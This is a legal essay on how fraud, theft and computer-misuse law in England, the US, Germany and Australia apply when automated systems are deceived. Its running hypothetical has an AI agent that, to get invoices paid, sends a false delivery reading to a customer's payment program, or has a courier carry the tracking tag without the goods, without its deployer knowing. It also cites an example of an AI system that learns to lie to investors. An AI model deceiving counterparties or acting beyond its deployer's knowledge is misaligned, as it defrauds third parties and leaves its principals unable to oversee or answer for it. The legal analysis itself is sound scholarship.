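# Legal accountability when AI agents deceive machines rather than people

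## What fraud law requires and why machines fit it badly

Fraud is the use of falsehood to obtain money, property or some other advantage. Fraud law developed around one person lying to another, as when a buyer pays because they believe a seller's lie. Companies now leave many decisions to pay, admit or approve to automated verifiers, which are programs that check a claim and act on the result without a person. The claims may come from AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. If an agent obtains a payment by giving a verifier false data, a court has to decide whether fraud law applies, whether some other offence does, and which person or company is legally responsible.

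Suppose a furniture wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of its deliveries and unpaid invoices. One customer, a hotel chain, uses a program that pays for each order as soon as it receives a delivery reading with an order number, a location and a time. On a Friday afternoon, the lorry with an order for the chain is still in the wholesaler's yard. The agent, whose task is to get every open invoice paid by the weekend, sends a reading that places the goods at the hotel at 14:02. The order number matches, and the program pays out £40,000. No one at the hotel chain looks at the reading, and the wholesaler's staff did not ask for it and do not know about it.

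If one clerk had knowingly told another the same story by telephone, few lawyers would hesitate to call it fraud.

### The elements of fraud

Fraud is both a civil wrong, the tort of deceit, for which the victim sues, and a family of crimes, for which the state prosecutes. The elements vary between them. A modern example is wire fraud, the US federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by material falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed its elements in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a "disadvantaged" small business, because the projects' funding rules called for such firms to take part. But that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting work itself was satisfactory, and the contractor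 made a gross profit of over $20 million. A jury convicted the firm and its manager, and the Court upheld the convictions.

Every fraud needs a falsehood, whether in words, by conduct or by a half-truth. The House of Lords held, by a bare majority, that a man who had decided not to pay for his restaurant meal committed a deception just by staying at his table, because a diner who stays seated gives the impression that he means to pay. An outright false statement is false whether or not anyone hears it, so the 14:02 reading qualifies regardless of anything the hotel chain did. Conduct is harder to classify when only a program receives it, because what conduct implies depends on how an observer would interpret it, and a program doesn't interpret it.

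The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means capable of influencing the victim's decision. In *Neder*, a 1999 case, the Supreme Court referred to the decision of the "decisionmaking body" that the statement addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Neder v. United States* brief quotes this wording from a later round of the same litigation. A payment program could easily count as a decision-making body, but other wordings fit a program less well. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Broadens Wire Fraud Liability to Include Fraudulent Inducement* (2025), a law firm's commentary, cites a line in *Kousisis* that ties materiality to the likely or actual behaviour of the "recipient". The Seventh Circuit's *Definition of Material*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts around Chicago, has jurors consider the decision of the "person" addressed. It also lets the judge name the victim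 instead, and a victim can be a company. These differences hardly matter when the statement is addressed to a person. *Kousisis* did not settle the proper standard, because the defendants had not contested materiality.

Reliance, the requirement that the victim act because of the falsehood, is the element that most plainly presupposes a mind. Under the deception offences in the English Theft Acts, in force until the reform of 2006, the prosecution had to show that the accused caused someone to believe something false and that this belief was at least one reason the person handed over the property. Wire fraud in the United States is less strict. Under the Seventh Circuit instruction, a falsehood need only be capable of influencing the victim. An American prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived, which is a real advantage when only a program processed the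 message.

The next element is loss or gain. The tort of deceit requires economic loss, but wire fraud does not. In *Kousisis*, the highway department got the paintwork it paid for, and this was no defence. Wire fraud does require that money or property be an object of the scheme, and the Supreme Court has confined those words to traditional property interests. Interfering with a government's power to regulate is not enough. So an agent that obtains £40,000 by a false reading has obtained money or property, while an agent that gets a regulatory approval in the same way may not have. None of this depends on a mind at the receiving end, because the money leaves the account whatever anyone believes.

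The mental element of wire fraud is an intent to "deceive and cheat", a phrase from a 2020 decision quoted in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *15.35 Wire Fraud*. This requirement is hard to apply when the sender is software and no human intended anything. It can also be hard to apply to a human sender. If deceiving means producing a false belief in a person, someone who knows that only a program will process the message can argue that he never intended to deceive. On that definition, the accused must intend to deceive a person, even though wire fraud law seemed to have removed the need for a human recipient by not requiring reliance.

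### The rule that only a human mind can be deceived

English lawyers usually trace that meaning of "deceive" to *In re London and Globe Finance Corporation Ltd* (1903). The company had collapsed, and the government's law officers had declined to prosecute its former managing director. Some shareholders wanted the liquidator to prosecute him using the company's remaining assets, and Buckley J allowed it. In passing, he defined deceiving a man as using a falsehood to produce a belief in his mind, and defrauding him as using that belief to make him act. The judgment became well known for this definition, which predates programs that act on claims.

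The Theft Act 1968 made the definition matter more by replacing the term "false pretence" with "deception". Its drafters wanted courts to look more at the effect on the mind of the person deceived and less at what the offender did, though they expected little practical change. Lawyers cite *Davies v Flackett* (1973), a case about a car park barrier, for the proposition that nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind. But even the short published note of the case adds that this may not hold for the purposes of the Theft Acts.

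*Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004) is the clearest statement of the rule that nobody can deceive a computer in English law. According to the Law Gazette report, Germany wanted Holmes extradited for allegedly using two colleagues' passwords to send more than $15 million from his employer, a German bank, to an account in Amsterdam. Extradition required that the same conduct would have been a crime in England, and the offence put forward was obtaining a money transfer by deception. Holmes argued that he had dealt with a computer and so had deceived nobody. The judges accepted the rule about computers but ruled against him, because the Amsterdam bank had credited the money only provisionally and he had deceived human beings by sending three messages confirming that the transfer was authorised.

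These cases give fairly weak support to the rule that a machine cannot be deceived, though lawyers repeat it with confidence. *London and Globe* did not involve machines, and the rule made no difference to the result in *Holmes*. The rule rests instead on the argument that a machine cannot believe a proposition to be true, so it cannot be mistaken about one.

A civil judge took the opposite view three years later in *Renault v FleetPro* (2007). A company ran a scheme that gave airline pilots a discount on new Renaults, but only three of the 217 orders in ten months came from members of the pilots' association. A director of the company had placed the other 214 and passed the discount to brokers, who sold the cars to the public. Staff keyed the discount code into a computer, and on the evidence no one at Renault considered whether a given order qualified. The law blog post *Defrauding a machine*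 (cyb3rcrim3, 2007) quotes Judge Seymour's view that a fraudulent misrepresentation can be made to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the machine would have processed the transaction differently if given correct information.

That test replaces the question of what the program believed with the question of what it would have done if given the truth. The hotel chain's program would not have paid. The test is sensible, and a counterfactual is much easier to prove than a belief. But the test comes from a first-instance civil judgment, and Renault's claim still failed because deceit requires a loss and Renault had profited from the orders, as Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* explains. A 2007 search by the blog found no reported American case on the same point.

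### The person behind the machine

The usual way round the rule is to treat the machine as a channel, like a letter or a telephone line, and to find a person at the other end. *Holmes* is an easy case because people received the three confirmations and relied on them when they lifted the reservation. An English court reasoned similarly about incitement in *Regina (O) v Coventry Magistrates Court* (2004), where the defendant was accused of inciting others to distribute indecent images of children through a website. The judges held that the accusation was of using the computer to incite another person to provide the service, not of inciting the computer itself.

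Courts have gone to great lengths to find a deceived person. In two payment card cases, *Charles* and *Lambie*, merchants had accepted cards from people with no authority to use them. The card issuer guaranteed payment, so the merchants had no reason to care about authority and probably never thought about it. The House of Lords still held that they were deceived, because an honest merchant who knew the truth would have refused the card. But a prosecution could fail if a shop assistant testified that she would have taken the card regardless.

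American statutes modelled on mail fraud focus on the sender's plan, punishing a "scheme or artifice to defraud". A mail fraud is complete once the fraudulent letter is in the post, whether or not it arrives. The blog cyb3rcrim3 argues that, under computer crime statutes with this wording, it is likewise enough that somebody used a computer to try to cheat a human being out of property, whether a person or a program processed the falsehood. This is probably a US prosecutor's best argument in the delivery case, if there is a human schemer to prosecute. The blog is more doubtful about civil claims, where the claimant would have to prove that "someone" was in fact defrauded.

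All of these arguments need a person who is involved when the payment is made. In the delivery case, the hotel chain's bookkeeper will see the payment in a statement at the end of the month and assume that the furniture arrived. The agent's reading caused that false belief, but the belief cannot be why the chain paid, because the money had already gone. Nor could the reading have influenced the engineers who wrote the payment program, since they decided to trust incoming readings long before that Friday. *Charles* and *Lambie* do not solve the problem either, because their reasoning attributes a thought to a merchant who was at the till. Without a merchant, that reasoning fails unless a court is ready to accept, as Judge Seymour was, that a machine can take the person's place.

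### Liability without a deceived person

Theft is the oldest alternative. In England it means dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to another, with the intention of permanently depriving the owner of it. The House of Lords has read "appropriating" so broadly that it covers taking property with the owner's consent, and even someone who receives a legally valid gift can be a thief if he is dishonest. Because theft doesn't require anyone to have believed anything, a person who uses false information to get goods out of a machine will normally be guilty of it.

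Theft covers only property, which excludes services and confidential information. Transfers between bank accounts also cause difficulty. In *Preddy*, a mortgage fraud case of 1996, the Lords held that the sum credited to a borrower had never belonged to the lender. The transfer reduced the lender's balance and gave the borrower a new claim on his own bank, which nobody else had ever owned. A charge of obtaining the lender's property by deception therefore failed. Parliament responded within the year by creating the money-transfer offence that later featured in *Holmes*, but that offence also required a deception. A prosecutor who charges the £40,000 as theft would have to identify carefully what property the wholesaler took from the hotel chain.

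Computer misuse law punishes unauthorised access to computers, or interference with them, whether or not anyone is deceived. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which protects practically every computer connected to the internet. Liability under it depends largely on two phrases. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.26 Computer Fraud*, a person acts "without authorization" if he has no permission to use the computer for any purpose, or if he keeps using it after the owner has withdrawn permission. A person "exceeds authorized access" if he may use the computer but uses it to obtain or alter information that he is not entitled to obtain or alter.

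Under the fraud provision, section 1030(a)(4), the prosecution must prove that the accused knowingly accessed the computer without authorization or exceeded authorized access, acted with intent to defraud, furthered the fraud through that access, and obtained something of value by it. If all he obtained was the use of the computer itself, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. A first offence carries up to five years in prison. The provision does not mention a deceived person, so the human-mind rule can apply only through the words "intent to defraud". The access requirement is the obstacle to most prosecutions for machine deception.

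The Supreme Court made that requirement stricter in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for money. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court treated authorization as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area of it. A user therefore exceeds his access if he opens a folder that is closed to him, but not if he has a bad reason for opening one that is open to him. The dissenters compared the case to trespass, where permission to enter land for one purpose is not permission to enter it for another.

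Under this test, the CFAA largely does not apply to the false delivery reading. The wholesaler had valid credentials for sending readings to the payment program, so the gate was up even though the reading was false. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* suggested that the decision would interest anyone who had ever bent the truth on a dating website, which is a similar situation. In a footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. That question would matter if the hotel chain's terms of use forbade inaccurate readings. The Congressional Research Service thinks that *Van Buren* in many respects forecloses liability for merely breaking terms of use, but that the footnote leaves some room for terms that put a whole area of a system off limits. A rule about accuracy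 does not seem to be that kind of term.

Legislatures can also write an offence that covers machines. Section 263a of the German Criminal Code requires improper influence on a data process instead of the deception of a person, and England's Fraud Act 2006 lets a false representation count as made when someone submits it to a device, with or without human intervention.

### Three ways to deceive a machine

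How well each of these routes works depends on what was false. The 14:02 reading is a case of false data. The sender was who it claimed to be and was entitled to send readings, but the content was untrue. This is the closest case to an ordinary lie, so it suits fraud law except that no person was deceived. It suits the CFAA badly because nobody bypassed an access restriction.

Computer misuse law is better suited to a false identity. Suppose the hotel chain's program accepts readings only from an independent haulier, and the agent logs in with the haulier's password. The agent has then entered the system without permission, which is what computer misuse law is meant to address. English judges reached this result in 2002 under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which then dealt with unauthorised changes to the contents of a computer. According to the summary in *Yarimaka v Governor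 of HM Prison Brixton* (2002) from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, making a computer record information as coming from A when it came from B manifestly affects the reliability of that information. Wright J's example, in *Zezev and Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton and another*, was a bogus e-mail that someone places in the files by misusing a password and posing as its holder. A provision of the CFAA might reach as far. It punishes a person who knowingly transmits information and thereby intentionally causes "damage" without authorization, and it defines damage to include any impairment to the "integrity" of data. One could argue that a false reading impairs the integrity of a delivery record even when the sender used its own login. But that interpretation would make many lies in online forms federal computer crimes, and the majority in *Van Buren* was wary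 of such results.

The hardest kind involves no false data. Suppose the readings come from a tracking tag, and the agent books a courier to carry the tag to the hotel while the furniture stays in the yard. The tag really was at the hotel at 14:02. The machine has measured correctly, but somebody has manipulated what it measures. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, give an example from their own research: someone who knows enough about the system can make a driverless car perceive a stop sign as a speed limit. Whoever alters a road sign has not logged in to anything, so the idea of unauthorised access is hard to apply. Judge Seymour's test is also hard to apply, since it supposes that someone gave the machine incorrect information. That leaves the half-truth, a true reading that conveys something false, in this case that the goods were where the tag was.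 A human reader would draw that inference, but a program only compares coordinates. Calo and colleagues warn that the law leaves real crimes uncovered if "hacking" excludes trickery, but may frighten off the researchers who look for such weaknesses if it includes trickery without clear limits.

### Who can be liable

An AI agent is not a legal person. It has no assets to pay damages, and a court cannot usefully fine or imprison it. The CFAA's definition of "person" ends with any "legal or other entity", but everything it names is a human being or an organisation. Liability must therefore fall on the developer who built the agent, the deployer who put it into service, or the user who gave it the task. In the delivery case, these are an AI company, the wholesaler, and the manager who told the agent to clear the invoices by the weekend.

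Rillotta and Robbins, former federal prosecutors, write in *The People vs. ChatGPT?* (2023) that a person who deliberately sets up an AI to deceive could easily be guilty of wire fraud. The agent is then a tool, like the telephone. They find the case much harder when nobody intended the deception. They suggest borrowing from corporate law, because American courts have held companies criminally liable for their employees' acts since at least 1909, even, in theory, when the employee acted alone. An AI agent also acts on a business's behalf and furthers its aims, which they write may be enough to impute its acts to the business.

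The analogy is weak on intent. When a company answers for a dishonest employee, the law attributes the employee's actual guilty state of mind to the company. The wholesaler's agent can carry out the act, but the law does not currently recognise it as having intent. Whose knowledge should stand in for a program's is a separate question, which the Singapore courts had to address in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute between trading programs. Rillotta and Robbins themselves warn that broad criminal statutes are usually poorly suited to novel theories, and they would prefer specific regulation.

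The hotel chain can still get its money back, because it paid for furniture that never came and a contract claim does not depend on anyone's intent. The developer is harder to sue, at least under the CFAA. The statute lets victims sue violators for compensation in certain cases, such as when losses reach $5,000 within a year, but it bars suits over the negligent design of software.

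## The Prestel hackers and the repair of English law

In 1981, Parliament extended the English law of forgery to machines. Prosecutors relied on the new wording against two computer hackers a few years later and lost, though not because a machine has no mind. Parliament then repaired the law with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made it a crime to enter or alter a computer without permission, and the Fraud Act 2006, which made it possible to commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a device.

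### Forgery by password

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen repeatedly broke into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. Subscribers dialled in from a home computer and typed a ten-digit customer number and a password. Gold and Schifreen used other people's numbers and passwords to obtain information they had no right to see, alter stored data and run up charges on other customers' accounts. Lord Brandon, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), accepted that they mainly wanted to demonstrate their skill as hackers. It had never occurred to them that they might be committing forgery.

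Forgery was a strange charge for this, but prosecutors had few others. Getting into a computer without permission was not yet a crime in itself. The deception offences required a deceived person, and only a computer had checked the passwords. Forgery law, however, already provided for machines.

Under section 1 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, a person commits forgery by making a "false instrument", intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and for that reason do something to their own or another person's prejudice. Read alone, this requires a human reader whom the forger hopes to fool, but section 10(3) provides that inducing somebody to accept an instrument includes inducing a machine to respond to it "as if it were a genuine instrument". Section 10(4) treats whatever the forger wants the machine to do as an act to a person's prejudice. Besides paper documents, the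 definition of an instrument covers discs, tapes and any other device "on or in which information is recorded or stored".

A jury convicted both men in April 1986. Each of the nine counts alleged that the accused had made such a device, but none identified it. The defence had not asked for details before the trial, and the judge finally asked the prosecutor what the instrument was when the prosecution case closed.

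By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the prosecution had an answer based on how Prestel checked a login. For each telephone line, the computer reserved a small area of memory called a user segment. When a caller typed a customer number, it arrived in one part of the segment and moved at once to another, the control area, where it stayed while the computer compared it with the customer file. The password went through the same check. If both matched, the computer let the caller in and erased the two entries. The prosecution argued that the control area was a physical device, made of chips or magnetic cores, and that it stored false information while it held a stolen number and password. On this argument, each man had made a false instrument by typing them in.

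The Court of Appeal found three faults in this argument. First, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had said in a 1973 report that a forged document carries one message about itself (this is a cheque) and another for the reader to act on (pay this sum). The user segment did not carry both. Second, "recorded or stored" suggests some permanence, and the computer held the entries only for a moment. Third, the machine provision required the prosecution to show that the men meant a machine to accept the false instrument, but the user segment was both the false instrument and the machine they had supposedly fooled. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, thought this reduced the case to an absurdity.

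The House of Lords decided the appeal on the second point alone. Lord Brandon held that "recorded" and "stored", in their ordinary meaning, both imply keeping something "for an appreciable time with the object of subsequent retrieval or recovery". The control area kept nothing for later, so there was no instrument and no forgery. The Lords left the other points undecided, including whether one machine can be both the forged document and its reader.

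The case therefore left section 10(3) intact. The section did not require a human reader, but it still required a document, and a typed password is closer to a spoken one than to a letter. The result was also partly due to the computers of the 1980s. If a system had kept every login entry for a month, the prosecution would have had a much better argument about storage, though the Court of Appeal's other two objections would have remained.

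Neither court regretted the outcome. Lord Lane described the men's conduct as gaining access to a data bank by a trick and said that if this ought to be a crime, Parliament should make it one. Politicians were already raising the issue. According to Hansard for 20 November 1987, the MP Alex Carlile asked whether the government would amend the definition of an instrument to cover hacking, and the minister only referred him to an earlier answer.

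### Permission instead of deception

Parliament passed a new statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, for "securing computer material against unauthorised access or modification". Section 1 makes unauthorised access an offence, so it no longer matters how long a computer stores a stolen password. Section 3, in its original wording, made it an offence to knowingly make an unauthorised change to a computer's contents with intent to impair the computer, hinder access to it or make its data less reliable. A change was unauthorised if the person who caused it had neither the right to decide on it nor the consent of someone who did.

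These offences do not require a person to have been deceived. But a machine on an open network routinely receives messages from strangers, and a court has to decide which of them its owner has consented to. That question arose in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006).

David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him after three months' work. One Friday in January 2004 he started a program called Avalanche, set to email the company until somebody stopped it. By Monday it had sent at least half a million emails. Most named Betty Rhodes, the company's human resources manager, as the sender. Lennon told the police he had wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up". The first judge dismissed the charge under section 3, reasoning that a mail server exists to receive emails and that the company had therefore authorised each one.

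The High Court disagreed. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone who runs a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving emails, just as a householder consents to visitors walking up the garden path. But the householder does not consent to a burglar on the path, or to having the letter box choked with rubbish. The judge suggested imagining that Lennon had telephoned Rhodes first to ask permission. She would have wondered why he bothered to ask if he only wanted to email her about his dismissal, but she would have refused to let him send half a million emails.

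The prosecution also argued that the false sender's name was enough to make the emails unauthorised. It relied on *Zezev and Yarimaka*, the earlier case about a bogus email placed in a company's files. Mr Justice Jack agreed that the company had not consented to malicious emails in its own manager's name, but he would not say that every email under a false name is unauthorised. A friend might send one as a joke, for example, and the owner's implied consent might cover it.

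The imagined telephone call resembles the test in *Renault v FleetPro*, where the judge considered how a program would have handled an order if given correct information. It also extends liability further than the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to in *Van Buren*. Under the American test, the furniture wholesaler's valid login largely protects it from liability for the false 14:02 reading. Under the telephone test, the reading was an unauthorised addition to the hotel chain's data, because the chain would have said no if the wholesaler had rung to ask whether it could report a delivery that had not happened.

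This is only an argument, because *Lennon* was about swamping a server, and a single false reading does not harm one. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, distinguished emails that overwhelm a system from emails the recipient merely does not want, and thought that an owner who does not filter out unwanted emails may have consented to them.

Stefan Fafinski was more critical of the Act. In *Cyber crime*, published in the New Law Journal, Fafinski (2007) saw *Lennon* as an illustration of the Act's apparent inability to keep pace with technology. That is a fair comment on the first judge's ruling, but the High Court had little trouble applying the Act's 1990 wording to an attack of this kind once it considered the emails as a whole.

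The High Court's ruling did not convict Lennon, because section 3 also required him to know that the change was unauthorised. Mr Justice Jack sent the case back and suggested the lower court consider what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked for permission. Lennon eventually pleaded guilty and received a curfew, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

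### Statements made to a device

The 1990 Act did not change fraud law. A person who used someone else's card details to pay an internet provider through its website might still commit no fraud offence, because no human being was deceived. The Law Commission had known of the problem since at least 1987, when its working paper *Conspiracy to Defraud* considered either extending the deception offences to machines or creating a separate offence.

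In a 2000 discussion paper, the Law Commission proposed to treat a machine's automatic response like that of a person who acts on a false statement without thinking about whether it is true, as shop assistants do with payment cards. Section 10(3) of the forgery statute was a partial precedent. Respondents agreed that dishonestly getting services from a machine should be a crime, but several objected to stretching the idea of a pretence that far.

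The objections persuaded the Commission to change course in its final report, *Fraud* (2002). Suppose a website sells information to subscribers. A non-subscriber might get in by typing a subscriber's password or by bypassing the password page. The Commission thought it absurd to treat these differently, just as it would be absurd to distinguish a thief who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine from one who opens it with a screwdriver. In its view, the wrong in such cases is taking a valuable benefit without paying, and the false information is incidental. It recommended an offence of obtaining services dishonestly, with no mention of deception. This offence became section 11 of the Fraud Act 2006.

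This reasoning works well when someone avoids paying a price, but badly for the hotel chain, which was not selling anything to the wholesaler. The chain's program paid out £40,000 because of a false reading, and without that falsehood the chain would have no complaint.

Parliament went further than the Commission had advised. Under section 2(5), a representation counts as made if someone submits it, or anything implying it, to a device or system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no person is involved. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The government reasoned that a false statement can also enter a postal system without reaching a person, and that treating software differently would be artificial.

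The Act's larger change was to punish what the accused does, whatever the victim believes or hands over. Under section 2, the offence is complete when a person dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to use it to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The Commission had recommended this partly because courts could waste time deciding whether a loss had occurred when the accused had plainly intended one. It also wanted to avoid the strained reasoning of the payment card cases, *Charles* and *Lambie*. It no longer matters whether the shop assistant cared who owned the card. If a dishonest person had sent the 14:02 reading, it also wouldn't matter whether the hotel chain's program paid or rejected it.

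The new definition of "false" also helps, because it covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones. In the version of the delivery case where a courier carries the tracking tag to the hotel without the furniture, every coordinate is accurate. But the reading implies that the goods have arrived, and section 2(5) extends to anything that implies a representation. A prosecutor could therefore allege fraud without claiming that the coordinates were wrong. It is less certain whether a camera or other sensor is "designed" for communications.

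Australian courts and legislatures approached machines differently. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man who had closed his bank account but kept his card used it to draw $200 from an offline cash machine, which was programmed to pay anyone whose card and code matched. He argued that the bank had consented through its machine, but the High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny, the older name for theft. The court held that a machine could not give the bank's consent and that no rule of law required treating it as a person with authority to do so. A machine's lack of a mind, which defeats a charge of deception, therefore helped the prosecution prove theft.

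Australia's federal Criminal Code also takes the route that the Law Commission abandoned. Its definition of deception includes conduct that causes a computer or other machine to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. New South Wales has similar wording, and an appeal there, *Moore v R* (2016), shows its limits. As Stacks Law Firm explains, a bank customer was sentenced to four and a half years, although he had not deceived the bank and the prosecution had to rely on the machine provision. The Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him. Under this wording, lawyers need not argue about what a machine can believe, but they must argue about what the accused was authorised to do, much as they did in *Lennon*.

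### The sender's state of mind

All of these reforms still require a guilty person. Under section 2, an untrue or misleading representation counts as false only if its maker knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. A clerk who types a false delivery reading makes the representation and knows the truth. Section 2(5) establishes that a representation to a device can count, but it does not establish who made the representation when an AI agent composes the reading. An agent is not a legal person, so the maker would have to be the wholesaler or someone who works there, and none of them knew about the reading.

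The Law Commission's 2002 report gives reasons to doubt that the words "or might be" cover everyone who deploys an agent, even though they all know that such software sometimes produces false statements. The Commission deliberately avoided the word "reckless", which English courts had sometimes applied to people who never thought about an obvious risk. It wrote that a person who is unaware that a statement may be untrue cannot be dishonest, even if any reasonable person would have seen the danger. Someone who knowingly runs a small and reasonable risk should also expect an acquittal, because that is not dishonest either. A manager who had seen three invented readings last month and left the agent running would be in a much weaker position than one who had seen none. Even then, the prosecution would have to prove that the manager intended to gain by means of a false reading, and not just that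 they wanted the invoices paid.

The Law Commission returned to the problem in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law* (2025), with an example about lies to people. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and no employee checks the messages. The system learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more agreements, so it starts making them. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. The Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the company "made" the statements, but thinks knowledge would be hard to prove, because the company knew that the system was making statements but not that it was making any particular one. Recklessness might fail too, if careful testing had made the risk look remote, and then nobody would be criminally liable.

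These investors have minds and were deceived. The gap in the example is entirely on the sender's side, so a rule like section 2(5) could not close it. Section 2 would probably be harder to satisfy than section 89, since it also requires dishonesty. The UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) judged the Act "able to cope with rapidly developing technology". That seems right when people lie to machines, but it is much less convincing when the machine is lying.

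### Reform since 2025

The Law Commission's discussion paper makes no proposals. It points out that the law already leaves some harms without anyone to blame, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability. It also raises the option, which it calls potentially radical, of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* notes the practical difficulty that the law would need a way to punish a system that committed an offence.

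The Commission's next programme of work, launched in September 2025, includes no project on crimes committed through AI. The ten projects that Whittaker (2025) lists in *Future Law Reform* include product liability and automated decisions by public bodies.

Reform of the 1990 Act has moved further, but with other aims. In May 2026 the government announced that it would include changes to the Act in a National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK* (2026), the plans include a new Cyber Crime Risk Order for the police and more freedom for security professionals to do their work. Critics quickly objected that the protection for researchers would be too narrow (The Record, *UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections*). The plans chiefly concern human investigators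 who fear prosecution, and would not settle whether a false reading sent through a valid login is unauthorised.

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to get near misses reported. Later that month the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should bear liability for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review of product liability. Martin (2026) writes in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government has not decided whether that would mean civil claims, statutory duties for software companies or both.

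## Cash cards, self-checkouts and Germany's computer fraud offence

Germany addressed lies told to machines in 1986, twenty years before England's Fraud Act 2006. Unlike England, it left its ordinary fraud offence unchanged and added a separate offence of computer fraud.

Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires that the accused deceive someone, that the resulting false belief lead that person to give up an asset, and that someone be poorer as a result. When a cash machine pays out on a forged card, these requirements aren't met because no person forms a false belief. Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), explained in *2 StR 260/01* (2001) that fraud presupposes human decisions, which computerised transactions lack, and that section 263a, the computer fraud offence, closes this gap.

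The offence of theft had left a gap for cash withdrawn with someone else's card. Klimke and Kretschmer (2016), in *Fälle Strafrecht BT Vermögensdelikte*, a casebook for law students, discuss a woman who takes her brother's bank card from his desk, uses his PIN to withdraw €150 and puts the card back. She is guilty of computer fraud. She has not stolen the card, because she always meant to return it. On the prevailing view she has not stolen the banknotes either, because theft in German law means taking a thing out of someone's possession without their consent, and the bank consents to releasing its notes whenever someone enters the right PIN.

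Section 263a, reproduced in Hochschule Mittweida's *Computerbetrug nach § 263a*, applies to anyone who seeks an unlawful financial advantage and damages another person's assets by influencing the result of a data process in one of four ways. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to a 2013 BGH ruling in the database of HRRS, an online criminal law journal, influencing the process takes the place of the victim's error and decision to hand over assets, which ordinary fraud requires. The process must also reduce the victim's assets directly, so the offence is not complete if the loss comes about only through a further act.

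### The four variants

Incorrect programming means tampering with the instructions a computer follows. In a 2016 case about gaming machines, reproduced in the legal database Omnilex (2016), the BGH held that using a hidden "back door" in the machines' software counted as incorrect programming. Laying unplanned steps over a program's existing steps is sufficient, even if the existing steps are not rewritten.

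Using incorrect or incomplete data is the variant of the offence closest to an ordinary lie. Data are incomplete if they leave out so much that the real situation is no longer recognisable. German creditors can apply for a payment order through an automated court procedure in which no one checks whether the debt exists. If the debtor does not object, the creditor can enforce the order. In *4 StR 292/13* (2013), the BGH treated an application based on an invented claim as a use of incorrect data, and based its comparison with fraud on the applicant's duty to tell the truth.

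The unauthorised use variant covers cases where the data are correct but the wrong person uses them. It applies to the woman with her brother's card. The BGH held in *2 StR 376/91* (1991) that it also applies to a person who withdraws cash with a forged card.

The last variant, other unauthorised influence on the process, is a catch-all with uncertain limits. In an exam solution from the Justizministerium Rheinland-Pfalz (2025), a state justice ministry, a man lowers a deposit bottle on a wire into a return machine, collects the 25-cent credit and pulls the bottle out again. According to the solution, he only started the machine's normal process and did not influence it. He may still be guilty of ordinary fraud, because he takes the voucher to a cashier, implying that he has handed over his empties. Like the tracking tag that a courier carries to the hotel without the furniture, the bottle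 was a real object that the machine measured correctly.

The wholesaler's false 14:02 reading is a much easier case. It contains incorrect data, which cause the hotel chain's program to pay out the £40,000 without any further step. If a clerk had knowingly sent the reading, a German prosecutor would not need to show that any person was deceived. But section 263a also requires an intention to obtain an unlawful advantage, and because an agent sent the reading, the prosecutor again cannot point to a human who had that intention.

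### The imagined clerk

"Unauthorised" could cover almost anything a machine's owner dislikes. Hilgers's *Examensübungsklausur*, a model answer for law students, sets out three ways of limiting the word. On the will-based reading, a use of data is unauthorised if it goes against the will of the person entitled to decide. The computer-specific reading adds that the program itself must give effect to that will, for example by asking for a password. On the fraud-specific reading, which the BGH now follows, a use is unauthorised if the same act would have deceived a human being in the machine's place.

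The BGH applies this comparison to the whole offence. In a 2016 ruling reported in the HRRS database, it accepted that it was narrowing the statute's wording, and held that section 263a covers only acts that would be fraud if a person had handled the transaction. The argument for this restriction is that the legislature wanted only to fill a gap in fraud law.

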